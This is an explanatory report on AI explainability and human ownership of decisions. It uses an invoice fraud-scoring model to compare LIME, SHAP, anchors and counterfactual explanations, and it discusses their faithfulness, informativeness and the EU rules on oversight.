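# When an explanation after the fact is enough for an AI decision, and when a person must own it

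## The question and the terms it needs

Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) in their own work commonly justify what it does in two ways. They can explain an output after a model has produced it, by showing what in the case led to it. Or they can name the person who made the decision and answers for it. Both ideas are older than the current models. MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s, had a component for explaining its advice (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*), and the research field that grew out of such work is now called explainable AI, or XAI. The study of people who supervise machines has its roots in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

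Suppose a company that buys from many suppliers uses a model to score each incoming invoice for fraud risk. The company introduces the model in three stages. At stage A, the score only orders the clerks' queue, with the riskiest invoices first, and a clerk decides what to do about each one. At stage B, the system automatically holds payment when the score is high. At stage C, the company adds an agent, an AI system that takes actions rather than only giving advice, and the agent closes the accounts of suppliers it flags as suspect.

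Suppose the score is wrong and an honest supplier complains. Is it enough that the company can explain the output then, or should a person have made the decision beforehand? At stage A, a clerk has lost a few minutes on a harmless invoice. The opposite mistake, placing a fraudulent invoice near the bottom of the queue, costs more, and nobody complains about it. At stage B, the supplier has been waiting for money, perhaps with wages to pay, but the company can still release the payment and explain why it held it. At stage C, the supplier has lost a customer and may already have laid people off by the time it receives an accurate explanation three weeks later.

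The model, its error rate and its explanations could be identical at all three stages. The stages differ in what the company has connected the model to.

### Outputs, recommendations, decisions and actions

An output is whatever the model produces, here a score. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) sort the outputs of AI systems into predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. A prediction, such as the fraud score, estimates an unknown value from known ones. A recommendation suggests an action, such as "check this invoice before paying". A decision, in the Commission's sense, takes effect without human intervention. The Commission adds that a recommendation becomes a decision once a system applies it automatically. The company can therefore turn a recommendation into a decision by removing the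 clerk from the process, without changing the model.

This report uses "decision" more broadly than the Commission does, because people make decisions too. A decision is the choice that determines what happens to a case, whether a person or a system makes it. An action is the step that carries out that choice, such as stopping a bank transfer or closing an account.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) drew similar distinctions when they divided the functions that a machine can take over into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Stage A automates the analysis and leaves the choice to the clerks. Stages B and C also automate the choice and the action, so this scheme treats them alike, although closing an account is clearly more serious than delaying a payment. The other measures needed to distinguish them are how far a system acts without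 approval, how many decisions it makes and how hard their effects are to undo.

Martens and colleagues point out that an AI system is more than its model. It usually also contains logic that links predictions to actions, along with business rules, black lists and white lists. At stage B the model supplies the score, but a threshold turns the score into a hold, and somebody at the company picked that threshold, probably some months earlier. If a supplier asks "why did you hold my payment?", an explanation of the score is therefore only part of the answer. A full answer must also include the choice of threshold.

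A score can amount to a decision even if the company calls it only a score. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) notes that the EU's Court of Justice, in a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision. Something similar can happen at stage A. If the clerks never get past the top third of the queue, and the company pays the remaining invoices when they fall due, the score has determined which invoices are paid without anyone looking at them.

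Baum and Laux classify a person's causal role in a decision process. A person is a "gate" if no decision comes out without their contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can only prevent or change its result. They draw the line between two adjacent levels of an older scale of automation. At the first, the computer acts if a human approves; at the next, it acts unless a human vetoes in time. A clerk who must approve every hold is therefore a gate, while one who may release a hold that the system has already imposed is a switch. Because the test concerns only causes, a clerk who clicks "approve" without reading is still a gate. Baum and Laux make clear that being in the right causal position does not give anyone the information, ability or authority to use it well.

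### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

An interpretable model needs no separate explanation because it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. For invoices, it might be a short list of rules that adds points when the supplier's bank details have just changed or when no purchase order matches the bill. A clerk could work out the score by hand. A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a model gave an output, produced afterward by a separate method or by the model itself. The company needs one when its model is a black box, meaning that the calculation is too complicated for anybody to follow or that the vendor keeps it secret.

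The word "follow" matters in that definition because an explanation can be accurate but unusable. Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, observe that any program on an ordinary computer can give a perfectly accurate account of itself by printing the contents of its memory at every instruction. They also warn that a person may be unable to tell whether an explanation comes from the process that made the decision or from an outside guess that happens to fit.

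The term "post-hoc" can mislead, because the explanation comes after the model's output but may well come before the decision. At stage A, for example, a separate method can attach reasons to each score before the clerk opens the invoice. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from CERRE, a Brussels research centre on regulation, distinguishes explanations that a person receives before deciding, those that arrive while a system is running, and those that come after a decision and let someone challenge it. A company that promises to explain a stage B hold if the supplier complains is promising the third kind.

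The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for avoiding post-hoc explanations where the stakes are high. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes an explanation of a black box as normally a second model that imitates the first. If the imitation were perfect, people could use the explanation instead of the original. Since they keep the original, the two must differ somewhere.

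For structured data (tables whose columns have a plain meaning), Rudin disputes the usual reply that black boxes predict better. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but a three-rule model based only on age and the number of past crimes was equally accurate. CERRE, however, says that demanding explainability can push developers towards rule-based models even where machine learning performs better, and names fraud detection as a field where this could be costly.

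Invoices consist largely of amounts, dates and account numbers, so they are closer to Rudin's kind of data than most things are, and the company could settle the matter by running both kinds of model on its past invoices. That test would not reveal that a fraudster could learn a list of rules short enough for a clerk to remember. The company would almost certainly build the agent at stage C on a large language model, and nobody can follow such a model's whole calculation, so the choice there is between a post-hoc explanation and none.

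### Explanation, oversight and ownership

An explanation is an account of why a system produced an output. Human oversight means that a person watches the system as it runs and can correct or stop it. Ownership means that a named person answers for a decision and has the authority, knowledge, time and means to make or change it. AI policies often mention all three together, but a company can have any one of them without the other two.

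Suppose the stage B system stores, with every hold, the factors that raised the score most. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) require an explanation to answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar-looking cases came out differently. The stored factors answer the first, so the company has an explanation for every hold. But nobody can stop a bad hold if nobody reads the file while the system runs, and nobody answers for the holds if no one's name is attached to them. Martens and colleagues worry about this situation, in which explanations create an "illusion of accountability".

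Oversight can also occur on its own. Suppose an engineer monitors the number of holds per hour, sees it jump on a Monday morning and shuts the system down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a definition of oversight that includes two activities, monitoring and intervening, and the engineer has done both. The engineer does not know why the model went wrong and has made no decision about any supplier.

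Oversight without ownership also has a less innocent form. Gaube and colleagues describe badly designed arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do it. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further and treats the phrase "human in the loop" as a reassurance that can let an organisation sidestep accountability. In both accounts, having a person near the system helps the organisation's reputation, whether or not it helps the supplier.

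Regulators have begun to treat oversight and ownership as separate jobs. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models asks developers to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance (European Commission, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026). The code covers the systemic risks of very capable models, and owning a risk is broader than owning one decision, but the same division of labour applies to individual decisions in areas such as accounts payable.

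A person can own a decision without an explanation of the model's output or anyone monitoring the model. Suppose the head of payments reads a suspect invoice, compares it with the contract, phones the supplier and closes the account. The head of payments owns that decision without having seen any explanation of the score, and there may be nobody watching the model. Strict product liability in the United States is similar. Doshi-Velez and Kortz explain that a manufacturer is liable for an injury caused by a poor design, and the court does not consider how anyone made the design decision.

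However, a name on the form does not prove that the person owned the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that an operator can remain responsible for a final decision while the system shapes their judgment by shifting their attention and confidence. If the head of payments had opened the file because of a bright red score, the telephone call might have gone differently.

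### Who the explanation is for

The claim "we can explain it" is incomplete without a stated audience. CERRE derives four audiences from European law: the data science team, the person operating the system, the person affected by the decision, and the regulator, judge or auditor. For the invoice model, they are roughly as follows.

| Audience | What they want to know | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Which features drive scores across many invoices, and where the model goes wrong | During design and testing, with time to study |
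| User (the clerk) | Whether to act on this score for this invoice | Before deciding, in a minute or two |
| Affected person (the supplier) | Why the company held the payment, and how to contest it | After the decision |
| Auditor | Whether the system as a whole, and a sample of its decisions, kept to policy and law | Afterwards, with records to hand |

Discussions of explainability most easily overlook the clerk's need, because many of the techniques began as tools for developers. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018), an earlier division of audiences, describes users as people who need explanations to decide whether and how to act on an output, and to justify having acted. CERRE gives the example of a bank officer who must understand why a system has flagged a customer for money laundering before reporting that customer to the police. Even these groups are broad. In *Human-Centered Explainable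 AI (XAI)*, Liao and Varshney (2021) prefer to start from the questions people ask. One clerk may ask several, such as why the score is not lower, what would have to change, and how often the model is right.

An explanation that helps one audience can harm another. A plain statement of what would have cleared the invoice would help a supplier most. But Martens and colleagues note that in credit scoring, telling an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have secured the loan reveals the bank's threshold. In fraud detection, the same openness shows a dishonest supplier how to avoid being caught. A chart of numerical weights that a developer reads easily means nothing to most suppliers. The purposes of an explanation can also conflict, because companies use explanations both to win acceptance for a system and to find its mistakes, and one polished to win acceptance may be poor at revealing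 mistakes.

### What "internal use" means

Internal use means using AI in an organisation's own operations rather than in a product or service it offers to customers. All three stages of the invoice example are internal in this sense. The term describes where the system is used and who works with it, but not who bears the consequences, which by stage B fall on a supplier outside the company.

The people inside can fare worse. Suppose the company adds another model, one that ranks the clerks by how they handle their queues, and a manager consults the ranking when choosing whom to dismiss. No customer ever sees it, and it can cost someone a job. The EU's AI Act puts systems of this kind in its high-risk class: the category covers AI intended for decisions on the terms of employment, on promotion and on termination, as Simmons & Simmons' *EU AIA draft guidelines on high-risk* (2026), a law firm's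 notice, summarises it. (The Act applies only in part so far and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.)

The ranking would not leave the high-risk class just because a manager makes the final choice. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reports that under the draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes that decision. On another law firm's reading, in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement counts only as evidence that the tool's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement on work a person has already done. A ranking that a manager opens before deciding whom to dismiss would have to fit one of those descriptions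 to fall outside the high-risk class.

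## How an explanation is produced after a model has given its output

Most programs that explain a single output don't need access to the model's internals, so they work on any model the company can query. They change part of the input, run the model again and record how the output changes, then summarise the pattern after enough trials. LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations can all work this way, but they produce different kinds of explanation.

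A model with two features, the inputs from which it calculates its score, is enough to show the differences. Suppose the invoice model uses only whether the supplier is new (N) and whether its bank details have changed since the company first recorded them (B).

| New supplier (N) | Changed bank details (B) | Score | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.10 | Released |
| Yes | No | 0.20 | Released |
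| No | Yes | 0.30 | Released |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80 | Held |

The company holds payment on any invoice that scores 0.45 or above, so it holds only the one with both features. N alone would add 0.10 to the lowest score and B alone would add 0.20, but together they add 0.70.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The method is based on the idea that even a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line close to a particular case. The program first describes the case in terms a person can read, such as the presence of certain words in a text. It then makes altered copies by switching off some of those features at random, and runs the model on every copy. Finally, it fits a linear model, which adds up one fixed number per feature, to the results, giving more weight to copies that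 resemble the original. Those numbers are the explanation, and the user can limit how many features appear in it.

Switching a feature off is simple when the feature is a word in a text, but an invoice always has some amount and some date. For tables, the program replaces the value with a fixed reference value or one drawn from a suitable distribution, as *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) describes.

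The two-feature model has only four possible inputs, so the company can try them all. Suppose the held invoice gets a weight of 1, a copy with one feature removed gets 1/4, and the copy with neither gets 1/16. The best-fitting linear model then gives 0.42 to N and 0.52 to B. If all four inputs count equally, these numbers fall to 0.30 and 0.40. If the weights shrink much faster with distance, the numbers approach 0.50 and 0.60. The invoice model is the same each time. Only the definition of "close" changes, and the user or the software's developer chooses it.

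The time needed to produce an explanation depends mainly on how many copies the program makes and how long the model takes to score each one. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 copies. Explaining a prediction from an image-recognition network took about ten minutes. Knab and colleagues note that repeated runs on the same case can give different explanations because the copies are random.

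### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley developed in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for the decision being explained and its output for a reference case, called the baseline. Here the baseline is an invoice with neither feature.

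For feature i in a model with d features, the Shapley value is:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent, so the second bracket is how much the score changes when feature i is added to S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all the features are put in random order.

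With two features, both weights are one half. N contributes 0.10 if it is added first and 0.50 if it is added after B. B contributes 0.20 if it is added first and 0.60 if it is added after N.

φ(N) = ½ × (0.20 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.30

φ(B) = ½ × (0.30 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.40

The two attributions sum to 0.70, the rise from 0.10 to 0.80. The combination itself accounts for 0.40 of that rise, and the formula splits this amount equally between the two attributions.

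Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three of these properties. Added to the baseline, they sum exactly to the output. A feature missing from the case gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its attribution does not fall. LIME's usual weights do not guarantee all three properties. With the first set of weights above, the fitted line gives the held invoice a score of 0.78 instead of 0.80. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose procedure, runs a similar regression with weights chosen to force the line through both the baseline and the actual score. For the invoice, it returns attributions of 0.30 and 0.40.

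With the exact formula, two features require four scores, and each additional feature doubles the number, so twenty features require more than a million. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the combinations, which introduces some error. For models built from decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values quickly.

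How hard it is to compute an explanation depends on the type of model. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, proved that common versions of SHAP are efficient to compute for linear regression, single decision trees and groups of trees that output a number. Exact computation is intractable in general for neural networks, even for the simplest version, and it is also intractable for groups of trees that vote on a category. Considering computation alone, a company with a tree-based fraud model should therefore explain the score rather than the hold-or-release label.

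Fraud teams often need explanations within milliseconds. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026), a study from the fraud-detection company Feedzai and the University of Porto, describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for this kind of data. The study's review screen, modelled on professional tools, shows an analyst the score, a bar chart of each feature's attribution and short written reasons that the software derives from the attributions. To save time, the researchers trained a second model to predict the attributions directly. Its top-ranked feature matched that of a much slower Kernel SHAP calculation 53% to 90% of the time, depending on the version of SHAP.

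### The choice of baseline

The calculation above compared the held invoice with one that had neither feature. Suppose the company compares it instead with an ordinary invoice from another new supplier, which has N but not B and scores 0.20. Both invoices now have N, so N gets 0 and B gets the whole difference, 0.60. A clerk would see the figure for "new supplier" drop from 0.30 to 0, although the model, the held invoice and its score had not changed.

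Sarpong and Commey work through a similar two-feature example and treat both answers as valid, because each comes from a different comparison. The first baseline suits someone who wants to know why this invoice scored higher than a routine one. The second is better for someone who already knows the supplier is new and wants to know what else was wrong.

*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) calls single-baseline values perhaps the easiest to understand, but raises the question of where to put the baseline. Many users avoid choosing a single case by averaging the attributions over a background set, such as last year's invoices. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) sets out this procedure for decision trees. If four-fifths of the background invoices have neither feature and the rest have only N, the attributions are 0.24 for N and 0.44 for B. They sum to 0.68, the difference between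 the score being explained and the background average of 0.12. The company still has to choose the background set, and one containing only new suppliers would give different attributions.

The program can fill in the absent features in two ways. It can draw their values from the background without regard to the features that are present, which may produce combinations that never occur in practice. Marzouk and colleagues call this interventional SHAP and note that Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP typically use it. Or it can draw only from cases that match the features already present, which gives conditional SHAP. This avoids impossible combinations but can give credit to features the model does not use. In a linear example from *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), an unused feature received as much credit as a correlated feature that the model did use. Similarly, a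 supplier's country could appear in an explanation merely because most new suppliers come from there.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of representing an absent feature. One uses only background cases with a particular output. For a held payment, the company might use only released invoices, and the attributions would then explain why this payment was held when those were paid.

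Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, argue that this variety makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice. Lundberg and Lee's theorem picks out one set of attributions only after someone has decided what "absent" means. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a different background changes the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate. More computing power therefore can't settle the matter. An attribution in the company's records is hard to interpret unless the baseline is stored with it.

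### Anchors

LIME and SHAP return a number for each feature, and a reader may struggle to tell whether those numbers apply to the next invoice. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) proposed an if-then rule instead. An anchor is a set of conditions that the case meets and under which the model almost always gives the same output, whatever the other features are. Its precision is the probability that the model gives the same output to other cases that meet the conditions. Its coverage is the probability that a case meets them. The original work looked for the rule with the greatest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

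There are too many possible rules to check them all, so the program starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It estimates each candidate's precision by keeping the rule's conditions fixed, filling in the other features from other records and running the model. These estimates hold with high probability. The program carries the ten best candidates into each new round, so it can recover from an early mistake. The explanations in the original paper took between a few seconds and a few minutes each.

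For the held invoice, the anchor is "new supplier and changed bank details", with a precision of 1. "Changed bank details" alone would qualify as an anchor only if at least 95% of invoices with changed details came from new suppliers. If 2 in every 100 invoices have both features, the coverage is 0.02. This model has only two features, so the rule repeats the whole invoice and doesn't help much. In a model with forty features, the clerk could learn from the same rule that the other thirty-eight rarely affect the decision once those two are present. Even in the two-feature model, released invoices can have a broader anchor, "unchanged bank details", because the company pays whenever the details are unchanged.

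Ribeiro and colleagues give examples of anchors from a lending model made of 400 decision trees. A credit score of 649 or less was enough alone for the model to predict a bad loan. For some applicants with middling scores, the anchor also had to include the size of the loan. Across their three datasets and three types of model, a single anchor covered between about 1% and 29% of new cases on average. Anchors get long when a case lies close to the model's dividing line. The anchor for one salary prediction, which the model made with a probability of only 0.57, needed nine conditions, so it applies to few other people.

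### Counterfactual explanations

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes explanations meant for the person affected by a decision. In its loan example, a rejected applicant learns what income would have been enough. The applicant then knows what to change, or what to dispute if the recorded income is wrong, without having to understand the model.

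To find a counterfactual, a program looks for an altered case x′ that gives the desired output and stays as close as possible to the original case x. In the original method it minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered case, y′ is the desired output, and d measures the distance between the original and altered cases. The program gradually raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points because one search may get stuck. The different results can serve as alternative explanations.

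The counterfactuals for the held invoice can be found simply by removing one feature at a time. Removing N leaves B alone, which scores 0.30, and removing B leaves N alone, which scores 0.20. Both scores are below 0.45, so either change releases the payment. The two counterfactuals are equally near by a simple count of changes, but removing B is more useful to the supplier, which may be able to go back to its old bank account but cannot become an established supplier by Friday. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which features those people can change.

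The distance measure affects the result much as the baseline affects SHAP. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score. They then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4. This absurd change counted as small because grades have a much narrower range than exam scores. When the researchers scaled each feature by how much it typically varies, the grade-point average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9.

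Dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation would not work for a rare yes-or-no feature. If fewer than half of all invoices have changed bank details, that deviation is zero, and the formula divides by zero. The company would have to count changes instead, or decide how large each one is. With forty yes-or-no features, checking every single change takes 40 runs of the model, and checking every pair takes another 780. Real software usually takes shortcuts, so it may miss the nearest case with another outcome. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a strong counterfactual, which is that nearest case, from a weak one, which has another outcome but need not be the nearest.

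### Local and global explanations

Each explanation so far is local, meaning it concerns a single output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves across many cases, which is usually what a developer or an auditor needs. Local and global explanations can rank features differently. Few suppliers change their bank details in an ordinary month, so B may account for little of the overall variation in scores, but the company would not have held this payment without it.

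One way to get a global explanation is to average local attributions over many invoices. If the baseline is the average score of those same invoices, the averaged attributions add up to exactly zero, so practitioners commonly average the absolute values instead. Another method, SAGE, applies Shapley's formula to the model's errors. Sarpong and Commey explain that it measures how much each feature contributes to the model's predictive performance over a whole dataset. Averaged attributions don't measure this, because a feature can change scores a good deal without making them more accurate.

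A company can also choose a small set of local explanations that together represent the model. Using data on people released from prison, Ribeiro and colleagues found that one anchor (a type of local explanation) covered about 5% of cases on average for a tree-based model, while ten well-chosen anchors covered about half.

Sometimes a single local explanation can expose a fault in the whole model. In the original LIME work, Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back for testing. The explanation for one post showed a problem that the accuracy figure did not reveal. The classifier gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

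### Which question each method answers

| Method | Question | Answer for the held invoice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near this case? | N 0.42, B 0.52, with the first set of weights above |
| SHAP | How much of the difference from the baseline belongs to each feature? | N 0.30, B 0.40, against an invoice with neither |
| Anchor | Which facts are enough to keep the output the same? | New supplier and changed bank details |
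| Counterfactual | What change would have led to another outcome? | Remove either feature |

These questions are all about the model. Sarpong and Commey warn against reading attributions as causal effects in the world. An attribution of 0.40 for changed bank details, for example, is not evidence that changing them makes a supplier more likely to commit fraud.

It is also easy to mistake a SHAP value for a counterfactual. Suppose a clerk subtracts the SHAP value for "new supplier", 0.30, from the score of 0.80, gets 0.50, and concludes that the company would have held the payment even if the supplier had been an established one. In fact, the model gives an established supplier with changed bank details a score of 0.30, and the company would have paid. The SHAP value averages the effect of "new supplier" with and without changed bank details. The clerk needed the counterfactual, which gives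 the score for an established supplier when the bank details have still changed.

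## When such an explanation is true to the model

An explanation is faithful if it reports what produced the output, and plausible if it sounds right to the person reading it. "We held this payment because your bank details changed" would satisfy most clerks, but it is unfaithful if the bank details had no effect and the model flagged the payment for its suspiciously round amount. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. In the LIME experiment on religious posts, one of the classifier's actual reasons for assigning a post to atheism was the word "Posting", which is absurd as a reason.

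A stand-in model can predict a system's outputs well without being faithful to it. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a tool courts use to predict re-arrest. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that this does not follow, because a model that uses race can imitate one that uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data.

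Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful. Günther and colleagues note that an explanation that merely repeats the score is perfectly faithful but gives the reader no new information.

Researchers have often tested explanations for something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness to the model. Of about 300 papers that proposed new explanation methods, a third evaluated them anecdotally, according to a count cited in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026). With images, researchers often rate an explanation as good if it highlights the part a person would look at, whether or not the model used that part.

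### Two models with the same attributions

Suppose a vendor offers the company another invoice model. It uses the same two features, new supplier (N) and changed bank details (B), but simply adds their effects. The company would again hold any payment that scores 0.45 or above.

| N | B | Existing model | Additive model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 0.10, released | 0.10, released |
| Yes | No | 0.20, released | 0.40, released |
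| No | Yes | 0.30, released | 0.50, held |
| Yes | Yes | 0.80, held | 0.80, held |

For the invoice with both features, against a baseline with neither, the SHAP attributions of the additive model are:

φ(N) = ½ × (0.40 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.50) = 0.30

φ(B) = ½ × (0.50 − 0.10) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.40

These attributions are identical to the existing model's, so a clerk would see the same score and the same two bars on the screen. But if an established supplier changes its bank details, the existing model scores the invoice 0.30 and the company pays, while the additive model scores it 0.50 and the company holds the payment.

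Neither explanation contains an error. SHAP values are averages, so many models share the same ones. If the lowest score is 0.10 and the highest is 0.80, SHAP attributes 0.40 to B and 0.30 to N for every model that scores B alone 0.10 higher than N alone.

Counterfactuals distinguish the two models. Under the existing model, removing either feature releases the payment. Under the additive model, only removing the bank-detail change does, because an established supplier with changed bank details still scores 0.50. But the company has to give the full list of counterfactuals, because a supplier told only "We would have paid if your bank details had not changed" can't tell which model the company uses. That sentence is true of both. An anchor would also distinguish them, because changed bank details are enough to guarantee a hold under the additive model but not under the existing one.

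### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues, in a November 2026 revision of their work, turn this kind of comparison into a general test. They start from a set F of functions that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows about it. For example, F might contain every decision tree. The recipient then learns the model's output f(x₀) for one case x₀, and afterwards receives an explanation of it. Each step can shrink the set:

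F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the same explanation of x₀ is valid

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function. That is a weak requirement, since the excluded function might differ from the others only at a single point that no real case will ever hit. So Günther and colleagues define a stricter property. Draw a random sample S of other cases and list the outputs that each function gives on them. The explanation is informative if there is a positive probability that some list was possible under F_predict and has become impossible under F_explain:

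P( F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S ) > 0

If the two sets of lists are the same with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative, and the recipient learns nothing certain about how the model treats any other case in the sample.

The two-feature invoice example passes this test. The score of 0.80 alone doesn't determine the other three scores, while the attributions determine the baseline score and the gap between N alone and B alone. Yet the existing model and the additive model both remain in F_explain. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary but by no means sufficient for a useful explanation. The explanation here is informative but can't answer an obvious question from a supplier.

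For larger sets of functions, common methods fail even this modest test.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient (the model's slope at the case) | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope | Functions whose slope is limited and can't change abruptly |
| SHAP, interventional version | Decision trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
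| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the precision is below 1 | Trees up to a fixed depth, or of any depth if the precision is exactly 1 |
| Weak counterfactual | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Strong counterfactual | None of the classes tested | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The proof for SHAP shows why the problem arises. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, such as whether the amount exceeds €5,000, and its depth is the greatest number of questions used for any one case. With no limit on depth, a tree can separate out a tiny region around any single case and give it any score. The SHAP values of an invoice depend only on the model's overall average and on cases that share at least one exact feature value with that invoice. So for any finite list of other cases, there is a tree that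 gives them any chosen scores and still produces the same attributions for the invoice. The negative results also hold for any finite number of explanations, although for anchors this requires that their rules don't overlap.

Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals describe the model's behavior across a region of inputs. For example, if the nearest invoice with a different outcome is two changes away, every invoice one change away has the same outcome as the original. Ordinary software usually returns weak counterfactuals, which don't give this guarantee.

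A depth limit makes SHAP informative because it caps the number of compartments in a tree, at 2^K for depth K. But the theorem holds for any limit, however large. A tree of depth 6 has at most 64 compartments, while a tree of depth 30 can have more than a billion. Fraud models often add up hundreds of small trees, and writing 500 trees of depth 6 as one tree could take a depth of 3,000. Such a model counts as simple under the theorem if the recipient knows the limit, even though one explanation might reveal almost nothing about the model. Günther and colleagues leave it to future research to determine how much information an explanation carries.

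Günther and colleagues' results cover tabular data, not text or language models. They also assume continuous features, such as an amount. The SHAP proof requires that other cases almost never share an exact value with the explained case, and yes-or-no features such as N and B break that condition. The test covers only what a recipient can conclude with certainty, but a clerk may be content with a conclusion that is probably right. Günther and colleagues say their results don't make such explanations useless. When a developer is exploring data or debugging code, an occasional misleading explanation may do little harm, because the developer checks further. They see the problem in high-risk uses, where the recipient relies on the explanation.

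### How often explanations disagree

LIME and SHAP gave different numbers for the held invoice, though both put B first. On real data, the order often differs too. Sarpong and Commey report an earlier comparison of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods that practitioners treat as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings.

Rawal and colleagues used four methods to explain a neural network's prediction that one person had diabetes, and got four different explanations. The gradient method ranked a score for family history highest. SHAP ranked glucose highest and counted body mass index against the diagnosis. LIME and integrated gradients both counted body mass index in favour of it, but LIME also gave weight to insulin, and integrated gradients to blood pressure.

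Sarpong and Commey caution that most disagreements between explanation methods come from comparing answers to different questions. Two methods should be expected to agree only if they explain the same output, use the same baseline, and alter the inputs in the same way. If they still disagree when all three match, the disagreement is worth investigating.

Explanations can also disagree when a company applies the same method to several models that perform equally well. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared models across 24 datasets and found that models with identical predictions could get substantially different attributions. Attributions mostly agreed between models of the same type, such as two tree-based models, but agreed much less between a tree-based and a linear model. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) measured agreement among similarly accurate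 models for interpreting street scenes, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Average agreement was 0.32 for one design and 0.07 for another, rising to 0.40 and 0.14 when the researchers counted only correct predictions.

This second pattern need not be a fault in the explanations, because faithful explanations of two models should differ if the models reach the same output in different ways. Rawal and colleagues make this one of their principles for judging explanations. The pattern is still awkward for the company, because if it replaces its tree-based model with an equally accurate linear one, a supplier may be given a new reason for the same decision on the same invoice.

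### When the supplier of the explanation has an interest in it

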